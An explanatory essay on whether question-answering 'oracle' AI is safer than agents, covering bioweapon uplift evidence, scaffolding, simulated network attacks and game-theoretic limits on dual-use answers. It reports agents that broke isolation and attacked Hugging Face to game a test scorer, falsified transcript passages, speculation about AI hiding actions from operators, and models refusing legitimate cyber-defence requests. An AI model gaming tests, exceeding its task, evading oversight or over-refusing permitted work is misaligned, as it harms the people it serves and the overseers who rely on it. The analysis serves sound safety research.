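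Aum's failure shows that wealth and scientific training don't guarantee success in biology, but better answers might still have helped. The cult's scientists had books and journals, but nobody outside the group they could safely ask why an experiment had failed. An oracle could have told them about some of their mistakes, though it couldn't have given them years of practice. The group also worked in secret under an authoritarian leader, so a lack of skill may not be the only reason it failed, and one case isn't enough to separate these explanations.

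The Active Site trial gives some reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is always a great obstacle. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn sterile technique, and how to judge the health of cells by eye, from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher or AI. Far fewer people completed the DNA assembly and virus production tasks. Tacit knowledge may therefore be a serious barrier in some kinds of work and a modest one in others, and biologists' expectations aren't a reliable guide to where it is serious.

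Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, goes further, arguing in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that tacit knowledge is ceasing to be a barrier. Part of his evidence is that AI models have designed working viruses. But trained scientists built those viruses in a laboratory, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a beginner could have built them.

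### Many steps in a row

Someone with a good chance of completing each step of a project may still fail at the whole. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera describes a seven-step plan in which each step has a 50% chance of working, so the chance that all seven work is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. She concludes that an unskilled attacker's chances would remain extremely low even if AI helped with some of the steps.

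That is right for a single attacker, but the improvement could still matter. If AI raised the chance of success at three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the plan would rise to about 4.6%. Out of a thousand attackers, about 46 would then succeed on average, instead of 8. Bostrom's argument about weapons that anyone could make depends on the number of people who try as well as each person's odds.

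Olvera's calculation also allows only one attempt at each step. Suppose an attacker could make up to three attempts at each, with a 50% chance of success each time. He would get past a given step 87.5% of the time and complete all seven about 39% of the time. To benefit from the extra attempts, he would have to notice each failure and correct its cause, and an oracle that is good at troubleshooting could help most with this. He would also need time, money and fresh supplies, and although he could repeat an experiment, he couldn't rehearse the release of a weapon. So the need to complete many steps protects people well against an attacker with few resources, but much less against a patient group with a laboratory.

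There seem to be very few such groups. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, successful biological attacks are extremely rare, partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI will give malicious people of ordinary talent the intelligence they lack, and allow those who already have expertise to do more damage. The trial tested only part of the first worry. METR notes in its commentary that trials of expert teams would be much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and there is no standard measure of success for a new design.

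### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes between help with known weapons and help with new ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report describing its tests of the model, Anthropic says that a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel weapon.

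An oracle that helps someone build a known weapon mainly saves them the trouble of finding and understanding existing information. To help with a novel weapon, it has to supply new ideas. Defenders would also know less about a novel weapon and might have no treatment ready.

Anthropic placed at least three of its 2026 models between the two thresholds.

| Model | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
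|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as capable | Below the threshold, but a much less clear judgment than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Treated as capable | Below the threshold |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Judged capable | Below the threshold, with some uncertainty |

A model below CB-2 can still be very dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In its summary for Opus 5, Anthropic reports no such finding and only places the model at CB-1, not CB-2.

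The wording of the threshold also affects which models cross it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier description of CB-2 focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the newer one, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a competent team without being able to replace a world-leading specialist might meet only the earlier description.

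These are a company's judgments about its own products, and outsiders can check them only in part. In an independent review, MCNAIR notes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run. These can be more realistic than automatic tests, but they are slower to repeat when a new model appears.

Anthropic's judgment about Claude Opus 4 and CB-1 is compatible with the laboratory evidence, though it can look stricter. In its *System card* (2025) for the model, the company said it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous uplift, and released it under stronger safeguards. Participants in the Active Site trial could use Opus 4 among other models, and the AI group as a whole did no better on the core tasks. Anthropic acted because it couldn't exclude a danger, based on tests that included planning and expert questioning, while the trial measured what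 beginners could finish by hand in eight weeks. A developer that waited for a trial to prove the danger would have to release the model first or delay it for months.

### Models that only design

Language models are an imperfect test of whether information can be dangerous without agency, because their training may have given them some goals. Specialised scientific models are a clearer test. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) distinguishes chatbots and agents from biological tools that produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. Such a tool returns a sequence on request. It doesn't hold a conversation or try to persuade anyone, and it hasn't been trained to have goals about what happens to the sequence.

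Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models to compose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that killed their target bacterium in the laboratory, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Wiblin, who interviewed Moulange for 80,000 Hours, writes that some of them outperformed existing viruses of the same family. These viruses don't infect humans, and viruses of this kind may be useful against bacterial disease. But the models had designed working viruses that didn't exist in nature, so their output went beyond summarising existing knowledge.

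In an earlier example from chemistry, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 on an experiment with software that a drug-discovery company used to design medicines. They had it look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including both known chemical weapons and new molecules. The software did this without any desire to cause harm, because its users had changed what they asked for.

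The researchers didn't make any of these molecules, so their toxicity is only a software prediction. Some may be impossible to produce, and others may be less toxic than predicted. A beginner would gain little from a list of 40,000 chemical structures, but a state laboratory with trained chemists could test the most promising ones.

These models also don't need the broad intelligence of a superintelligent oracle. A fairly small model trained on the right biological data can design new viruses like those from Stanford and the Arc Institute. So removing a machine's goals or limiting its knowledge to a single science doesn't make its answers safe. The main protection against a dangerous design is the difficulty of building it, which is smallest for organisations that already have the skill, equipment and money.

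## What does the ability to act add?

An oracle's answer has no effect until someone acts on it. In a biology laboratory, that takes equipment and practical skill. But much other work is done entirely on computers, where a short program can carry out an answer as easily as a person can. If anyone can turn an oracle into an agent by writing such a program, leaving out the ability to act may do little to lower the risk. How much it helps depends on how many people would convert the oracle, and on what an agent can do that a person with the same answers can't.

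### How a scaffold makes an agent

A scaffold works in a loop. It sends the oracle a prompt that describes a goal and the current situation, followed by the question of what a capable agent would do next. It carries out the answer, for instance by running a command or sending an email, then adds the result to the description and sends the prompt again. Even if the oracle retains nothing between questions, the description serves as a memory. The oracle also needs no goal of its own, because the question is what somebody with that goal would do.

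An oracle that writes text is the easiest to convert into an agent, because it can name the next action directly. The predictor in Scientist AI only returns probabilities, so a scaffold would have to supply possible actions and query the predictor for the probability that each leads to the goal. If an ordinary language model generated 50 actions at each of 32 steps, the predictor would have to answer 1,600 questions, which is little work for a computer. The converted system could only choose among the actions it was given, so it would be a poor agent if those were poor. Only the guardrail could stop the predictor from answering the dangerous questions.

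An oracle that writes plans might recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post from the early debate, describes a user who asks a tool AI for the best plan that is within the user's means. The AI is one of those means and may be the most effective, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The tool would not need to want freedom to propose this. A predictor wouldn't propose anything, but if a user asked it whether a committee or an AI agent would finish a project sooner, its honest estimate might amount to the same advice.

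Conversion is therefore cheap, but somebody has to decide to do it. An unconverted oracle does nothing after its users go home.

### Why agents might displace tools

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people to make this decision, partly because of speed. If a person takes up half the time a task requires, even an infinitely fast machine can at most double the output, because the person's half still takes as long as before (Amdahl's law). If the machine becomes 100 times faster at its half, the person accounts for 99% of the time the task now takes, and a competitor who removes the person works about 100 times faster still. The speed gained by removing the person therefore grows as the machine improves.

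People can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the humans mainly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a slip of the mouse. A human check helps only while the person can spot errors that the machine misses.

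Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose the highway engineer wants to know at which of 1,000 load levels a joint starts to crack. She may need on the order of 1,000 tests to find the exact level if she picks loads at random, but only ten if she always tests the middle of the remaining range. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this form, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error rate *ε* from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*).

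YouTube's recommendation system used to predict which videos a user would watch. Engineers then trained it to account for how each recommendation would affect what the user did later. According to Gwern, the work's lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, because the system could lead users "toward a different state". The system could still only recommend videos, but it had become more goal-directed. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this kind of change.

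Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. It doesn't show how much better the agent would be, or whether it would be safe.

Gwern uses the word "action" very broadly, to include choosing which part of a question to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. Only the experiments need contact with the outside world, and the engineer could run those herself on an oracle's advice. An oracle can therefore get many of the advantages of choosing without having goals about the world, except perhaps the narrow goal of searching well. The argument about speed is harder for defenders of oracles to answer, because a more accurate oracle doesn't shorten the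 time people take to act on what it tells them.

### From chatbots to the agents of 2026

Most of Gwern's examples are older than ChatGPT, so the years since are a fair test. The economic prediction has held up well. Companies that began with chatbots went on to sell agents that write and run software. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the labs are trying to make AIs agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against this technology, but the companies' products support their claim on this point. Chatbots are still around, though developers now often use one model both to converse and to act.

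The prediction about learning has a more mixed record. According to Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), current models first learn to imitate human text, and they see most of their data and acquire encyclopaedic knowledge at this stage. Developers then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to reward the models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, for completing tasks with software tools, and for pleasing human raters.

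Most of a 2026 model's knowledge thus came from predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how Gwern thought a tool would learn. This method achieved more than the essay suggests, but trial and error then added a great deal. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned in the same order. By Gwern's account, it reached a professional's level by learning from human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

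The makers of an oracle could copy part of this recipe. Rewarding a model for correct answers to fixed problems improves its reasoning without rewarding any effect on the outside world. Rewarding it for finished tasks or satisfied raters does reward such effects. An oracle trained only on fixed problems might answer very well, but its owners would still face the pressure Gwern describes, because customers don't want to pay for instructions when they can buy a finished repair.

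### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Attacks on computer networks show most clearly what acting adds, because they don't require a laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

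Later in the spring, a newer version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the two versions of Mythos may differ less than their scores do. The newer version was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

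AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than this trend predicted.

An agent can get through so many steps because it sees what went wrong and tries again. Suppose it has an 80% chance of success each time it tries a step. With one try per step, it would complete all 32 steps 0.08% of the time. Allowing up to two tries per step would raise this to 27%, and up to three would raise it to 77%. A written plan can't adapt this way unless somebody reports each failure to the oracle and asks for a correction.

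The calculation assumes that failures have no consequences for the attacker, which was nearly true in AISI's simulation. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. On a guarded network, the second try might alert the security team. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody directs it and gives it access, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

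### Would written advice do as well?

AISI didn't test people who followed a model's written advice, so any comparison has to rely on estimates. In this kind of work, a person can do the scaffold's job by typing what the oracle suggests and copying back the result. This takes patience but not the manual skill that laboratory work requires. If an attack took 1,000 such exchanges at two minutes each, the person would need about 33 hours, which is less than a working week. That estimate may be too low, because AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 5,000 hours, but much of that text would be the model's own reasoning and repeated material, which the person could skip.

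An agent might save an attacker a few days of dull work on a single target, but far more when there are many targets. Attacking 1,000 companies at 33 hours each would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. If the attacker could pay for the computing, 1,000 copies of an agent could attack them all in the same week.

A thousand people with an oracle could do it too, but the organiser would have to recruit them and rely on their silence. If each recruit had a 1% chance of going to the police, the chance that nobody did would be about 0.004%. Recruits also get tired or frightened, and some would stop when they understood what they were doing. Copies of an agent might refuse if their developers had trained them to, but a scaffold around an oracle without a guardrail carries out the next answer. The need for willing helpers has protected society against large crimes, and agents weaken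 that protection much more than answers do.

The benefit is smaller when physical processes take most of the time. If planning takes one day and growing cells in a laboratory takes three weeks, instant planning only shortens the project from 22 days to 21. An agent that controlled laboratory robots could repeat failed experiments without rest, but it couldn't make the cells grow faster.

Even if a company offers only an oracle, attackers may be able to build an agent from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. In a separate evaluation, AISI found that one such model trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap was wider on long simulated attacks than on narrow tests of skill.

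### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents can also do harm that no malicious user requested. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into a piece of software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. Their recorded reasoning shows that they joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

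The trouble began with tasks that were impossible by mistake. Agents given one of these tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

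In METR's account, the agents persisted and coordinated on a scale that people would struggle to match. They worked on the problem for days. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. One agent acted as an organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the organiser's instructions.

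The evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. METR hadn't seen those findings in advance and didn't check them. The agents in the incident were also already working on hacking tasks, so it doesn't show that an agent that books flights would behave the same way.

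Bengio offers a general explanation. He hypothesises that after trial-and-error training, a system acts as though it were still pursuing whatever earned rewards, and that agents with overlapping goals have reason to communicate and cooperate. He expects such behaviour to become more severe as systems become more capable, unless developers change how they train them. Bengio is promoting an alternative, Scientist AI, but his explanation fits what METR found.

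An oracle in the same position could at worst have suggested the attack to a researcher, who could have said no. The agents didn't need a dangerous answer from anyone, because they found what they needed by trial and error. This is the best evidence so far that removing the ability to act prevents some harm. But a scaffold could bring the harm back if it repeatedly queried an honest oracle about what an agent determined to pass the test would do next, and then acted on the answers, because the true answer might be to cheat.

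### What an AI would need to cause extinction

The attack on Hugging Face was nowhere near a catastrophe. For the 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

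They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000. It would have to kill 99.99995% to leave only 4,000. The team thought that a combination of engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach those too. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, though deliberately producing much stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could make the planet uninhabitable.

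Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to carry out. The AI would need four things. It would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions. It would also need to keep operating without people, because somebody or something would have to pursue the survivors after society collapsed. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the report's conclusion as being that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could still cause considerable devastation.

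A person with an oracle could meet some of these requirements by supplying the objective and using the oracle's help to gain control and deceive others. But human attackers would struggle to continue after a collapse that was killing them too. They could leave a machine to finish the work, but it would have to be an agent. Smaller catastrophes don't require anyone to outlast society. An attack that stopped after killing a billion people would still be the worst disaster in history. RAND's analysis therefore suggests that the ability to act matters most for extinction, and that answers alone could be enough for a smaller disaster.

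The study may overstate how hard it is to cause extinction, because it assumes that people still control the world when the AI attacks. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had already taken control could order some people to kill others, and could take as long as it needed. If that is right, the decisive event is the loss of control, which may come long before any deaths. That makes the difference between an oracle and an agent larger, since a system without goals has no reason to take control. The study also covers only known threats, so it can't rule out an accident with a technology that doesn't exist yet.

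### Agents that consult oracles

An AI agent with harmful goals could also consult an oracle for knowledge it lacks. Sarma and Hay (2017) point out in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that "oracle" can also mean a component that a larger AI system queries about one subject, such as software that solves equations. This software is harmless when people use it for mathematics, but they warn that a larger system could exploit its flaws to hide a plan from people by giving them answers that are hard to verify.

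How much danger the oracle adds depends on what the agent can already do. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, two of which need expert chemistry. An agent has a 95% chance of completing each of the other eight steps but only a 10% chance at each chemistry step, so it would complete the whole project about 0.7% of the time. If an oracle raised its chance at each chemistry step to 90%, it would succeed about 54% of the time. But if the agent were already a good chemist, with a 90% chance at each chemistry step, and the oracle raised this to 95%, its overall chance would rise only from 54% to 60%.

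If Gwern is right that the best agents will be at least as intelligent as the best tools, oracles would add little to the most capable agents. They could add a lot to weaker agents, such as an unsupervised open-weight agent running on somebody's own computers. Specialised scientific models could also help an agent with broad skills but little knowledge of biology. An agent might also gain from asking about people. A reliable estimate of whether its operators would notice an action would help it stay hidden, even if it already knew how to carry out the action.

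*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models used as tools don't threaten humanity directly, but build up a stock of planning ability that dangerous agents could use as soon as they arrived. It concludes that if people are going to build agents anyway, it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools, so that the first powerful agents appear while the stock is still small.

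This advice made more sense when tools and agents looked like separate technologies. The agents of 2026 run on much the same models as chatbots, so they would gain little planning ability from access to a chatbot. They could gain much more from a successful Scientist AI, because it is supposed to understand the world better than any agent of its time. Its makers would want to use that understanding to check what agents do, but an agent that got access to the predictor without its guardrail could use the same understanding against the makers.

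## Can an oracle help good users without helping bad ones?

An oracle would be much less dangerous if it could word its answers to help only well-meaning people, but good and bad users often need the same information. Suppose somebody asks which tactics a hostile colleague might use to make them miserable at work. A list would help both a person who wants to be prepared and a bully. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) begin *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* with this example. They asked the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 for an answer that would help the person only if the question was sincere. It replied that no answer could do this completely, and suggested steps such as keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. This advice would help a target more than a bully, but the list might have helped the target even more.

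Because one chatbot reply can't show whether a cleverer oracle could do better, Mattsson and colleagues studied mathematical games in which an oracle advises a defender and an attacker without knowing which is which. They proved that in a large class of these games, no oracle can always give the defender all the help she needs without also giving the attacker all he needs.

### Why a good defence plan gives away the attack

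A small game shows how the proof works. The highway engineer can guard one of two bridges, and a saboteur will attack one of them. She loses nothing if he attacks the bridge she is guarding. Otherwise, she loses 3 if he attacks the large bridge and 1 if he attacks the small one. She shouldn't always guard the large bridge, because he could then always attack the small one and she would lose 1 each time. Her best plan is to guard the large bridge with probability 3/4, which makes her average loss 0.75 whichever bridge he attacks. This is her maximin strategy, the plan with the best result she can guarantee. His best plan, the minimax strategy, is to attack the large bridge with probability 1/4, which makes her average loss 0.75 whichever bridge she guards.

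The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. With two bridges, anyone can find both plans on paper. With a great many options on each side, finding a plan takes much more computation, and Mattsson and colleagues assume that neither player can always manage it unaided. The oracle has no such limit. They prove that three conditions can't all hold:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game of this kind, the oracle gives the defender enough information to compute her best plan.
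- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the oracle's information is not enough for the attacker to compute his best plan.
- No situational awareness: the oracle's advice is public, so both players can read it and have everything they need to interpret it.

Suppose the first and third conditions hold. The attacker reads the same advice as the defender, and the theorem assumes that he can solve any problem she can, so he can compute her best plan too. From her plan, he can see which of her options are worth using and which attacks do best against them. His own best plan uses only those attacks, in proportions that make all of her useful options equally good. In the bridge game, he needs a probability *q* of attacking the large bridge that makes her loss the same whichever bridge she guards:

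1 − *q* = 3*q*, so *q* = 1/4

A larger game has more equations, but he solves them the same way. He can still compute his best plan, so the second condition fails. This shortcut works in every game without certain exact ties between options, which is almost all games.

The theorem assumes an attacker who can solve problems in a class called DET but nothing harder. This class includes solving the equations, and many processors working in parallel can solve its problems very quickly. Finding a plan from scratch is harder, and computer scientists suspect that part of the work has to be done one step at a time. An attacker who could compute more might find his plan without advice, so the oracle would make no difference. One who could compute less might not be able to turn the good user's plan into his own. The result therefore matters most for attackers who can adapt a good plan but couldn't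 have found it themselves.

Ordinary software can solve quite large games of this kind, so few real attackers have exactly this limit. Mattsson and colleagues add a second game that contains a harder problem. A defender divides guards of different strengths between a left and a right target, and the attacker strikes one target with a force equal to half the guards' total strength. The stronger side wins. A coin toss decides a tie on the left, while the defender wins a tie on the right. If some division of the guards makes both targets equally strong, the attacker should strike the left target two-thirds of the time. Otherwise he should strike each target half the time. With guards of strength 3, 5, 6 and 8, an equal division is easy to find (3 + 8 = 5 + 6), but with hundreds of guards nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The defender's best plan uses an equal division whenever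 one exists, so an attacker who sees the plan learns whether there is one.

Any two of the three conditions can hold together. The oracle can advise the defender privately, publish its advice for everyone, or say nothing.

The theorem doesn't show how much damage the attacker does with his plan. An engineer who follows her own best plan loses 0.75 on average, even if the saboteur has read it. People who never asked the oracle are the most exposed. Suppose an engineer in a neighbouring region always guards her large bridge. Without advice, the saboteur always attacks large bridges, so she loses nothing. Once he has his best plan, he attacks her small bridge three-quarters of the time, and she loses 0.75 on average.

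### The treasure game

In their second model, Mattsson and colleagues drop the limits on computing and assume that the players lack a fact. A treasure worth 1 lies in one of two places with equal probability, and the defender and the attacker each choose one place to search. If only one of them chooses correctly, that player takes the whole treasure. If both or neither choose correctly, each gets 1/2.

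Without advice, the two players are in the same position, so each expects 1/2. If the oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always goes to the right place. She gets 1/2 when the attacker also guesses correctly, which happens half the time, and 1 otherwise, so she expects 3/4. If the oracle tells both players, they both go to the right place and split the treasure every time, so the defender gets 1/2, the same as she expects without advice.

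The result changes if the players start with different information, a case that Mattsson and colleagues leave to later research. If only the attacker knew where the treasure was, the defender would expect 1/4, and public advice would raise that to 1/2. If only the defender knew, public advice would lower her expectation from 3/4 to 1/2. In this game, publishing the truth helps whichever side knew less. This suggests that a public oracle would do more good where skilled attackers face uninformed defenders than where experts already know the danger and most would-be attackers don't.

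An oracle can sometimes help the defender by publishing only part of what it knows. In another of the paper's games, the world is in one of four equally likely states, and each player has two options. In states A and B only the defender's choice matters, and she wins if she picks the right option for that state. In C and D only the attacker's choice matters, and he wins if he picks the right option. Without advice, each player wins half the time. If the oracle always reveals the state, the defender wins in A and B and the attacker wins in C and D, so each still wins half the time.

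Now suppose the oracle reveals the state when it is A or B, but sends the same message in C and D. The defender always wins in A and B. In C and D, the attacker knows that his choice matters but not which option is right, so the defender still wins half the time. Her overall chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and everything the oracle says is public and true.

Real oracles could do something similar with facts that mainly help one side. For example, an oracle could say which antidote works against a poison, which a hospital needs to know, but not which poisons have no antidote, which a poisoner would like to know. But if it published an antidote for every treatable poison, people could work out which poisons are untreatable by checking which ones were missing from the list. The oracle also has to work out which facts to release, and Mattsson and colleagues cite earlier research showing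 that finding the best public message can be computationally intractable even in simple security games.

### How an oracle's help can leave a defender worse off

An attacker who knows that a defender has a capable adviser may change his behaviour, and this can harm the defender more than the advice helps her. In one of the paper's examples, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know which, and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table shows what each of them gets.

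| Attacker's choice | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | She gets 0, he gets −2 | She gets −10, he gets 3 |
| Minor attack | She gets 2, he gets 1 | She gets 2, he gets 2 |
| No attack | She gets 3, he gets 2 | She gets 3, he gets 0 |

Without an AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack. He chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether she is strong or weak.

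Her results change if an AI can publicly prove how strong she is and chooses its messages for her benefit. If she is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away, and she gets 3. The attacker therefore takes silence to mean that she is weak, so when the AI is silent he launches a major attack and she gets −10. Her average falls from 2 to −3.5, although the AI did the best it could for her at each point. She would have kept her average of 2 if the AI could have committed in advance to staying silent whether she was strong or weak.

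An oracle without goals wouldn't choose its messages for anyone's benefit, but companies could produce the same result by publishing its answers. If it reliably assessed their security, companies with good results would advertise them, and attackers would infer that the rest were weak.

Private advice can also hurt the person who receives it. In another of the paper's games, a defender may guess which of two equally likely states the world is in, and she loses 10 if she is wrong. Without an AI, she declines to guess, the attacker responds to this caution, and she gets 3. If an AI privately tells her the state, guessing correctly is always better for her than declining. The attacker foresees this and changes his move, leaving her with 2. He gets 1 with or without the AI.

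### What the zero-sum assumption leaves out

The main theorem covers only zero-sum games, so it doesn't apply to the last two. Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because helpfulness and harm are easy to define exactly in them, and they don't claim that most real conflicts are zero-sum.

In a zero-sum game, no public answer can leave both sides better off, but in real conflicts one often does. In the table above, a strong company that can prove its strength gets 3 instead of 2, and the attacker gets 2 instead of 1 by avoiding a pointless attack. Criminals who want a ransom and governments that fear a war share some interests with their opponents, and even someone planning a plague may share their victims' interest in surviving it.

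The assumption also leaves out everyone who isn't in a contest. If a published treatment saves 1,000 patients and helps one poisoner kill a victim, the answer has done far more good than harm, but a zero-sum game between a doctor and a poisoner doesn't count the benefit to the patients. So the theorem shows that an oracle can't give every defender the best possible help and still withhold the best possible help from attackers if all of them can read the same answers, but it doesn't show that public answers are harmful on balance.

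An oracle could also give advice that is good but not the best. Mattsson and colleagues suggest giving answers that let the reader compute only an approximate plan, though they add that developers face competitive pressure to give honest users as much help as possible.

### When small risks add up

Since most users mean well, the risk from a single answer can be tiny. Suppose one asker in a million is malicious, and one malicious asker in a hundred succeeds in causing a disaster with the answer. Each answer then carries a risk of 1 in 100 million, which is easy to accept when the answer might help a doctor. But if the oracle gives 100 million such answers, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

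1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If an oracle gave such answers to 100 million people, about 100 of them would be malicious, and on average one of those 100 would succeed. A service that gave ten million such answers a day would reach 100 million in ten days.

The chance of at least one disaster depends on whether attackers succeed or fail independently of each other. Suppose instead that the method in the answer has a 1% chance of working for every attacker who tries it and a 99% chance of working for none. Each answer still carries a risk of 1 in 100 million, but the chance of at least one disaster is only about 1%. If the method does work, about 100 attackers will succeed, so the average number of disasters is one, the same as when attackers succeed independently. A developer who looked only at the chance of a first disaster would therefore miss much of the danger.

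The guardrail proposed for Scientist AI, which withholds an answer if it raises the log-odds of a defined harm too far, could also miss the total risk. Suppose the designers define the harm as a catastrophe anywhere this year, and its probability without the answer is 1 in 1,000. An answer that adds a risk of 1 in 100 million raises the log-odds by about 0.00001, far below any practical threshold. If they define the harm as a catastrophe caused by this particular asker, the answer might raise the probability from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million. That raises the log-odds by 4.6, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. But it would also refuse the other 999,999 askers unless the predictor could distinguish them from the malicious one.

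A developer could set a limit on the total risk instead. To keep the chance of a disaster across 100 million independent answers to 1%, safeguards would have to remove 99% of the original risk, leaving an average risk of 1 in 10 billion per answer. Removing 90% would leave a chance of about 10%. If ten companies each kept to a 1% limit, the chance that at least one of their oracles contributed to a disaster would also be about 10%. Nobody can measure such small risks directly, because a developer might have to watch 100 million answers to see one disaster. Any limit would have to rely on estimates of how many users are malicious and how often they succeed.

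### Refusal

The simplest safeguard is to refuse dangerous questions, but this makes the oracle less helpful to honest defenders, who may need the answers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models have refused requests from many network defenders at high rates. Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software and test whether those flaws are exploitable, so their requests can be hard to tell apart.

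When a model refuses dangerous requests, honest security specialists can lose a lot of help. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often the company's models complete advanced security requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. When OpenAI removed the filters around the model for approved defenders, the figure rose only to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote and ran the test, and chose requests that ordinary models are likely to refuse, so the 1.5% figure doesn't describe security work in general.

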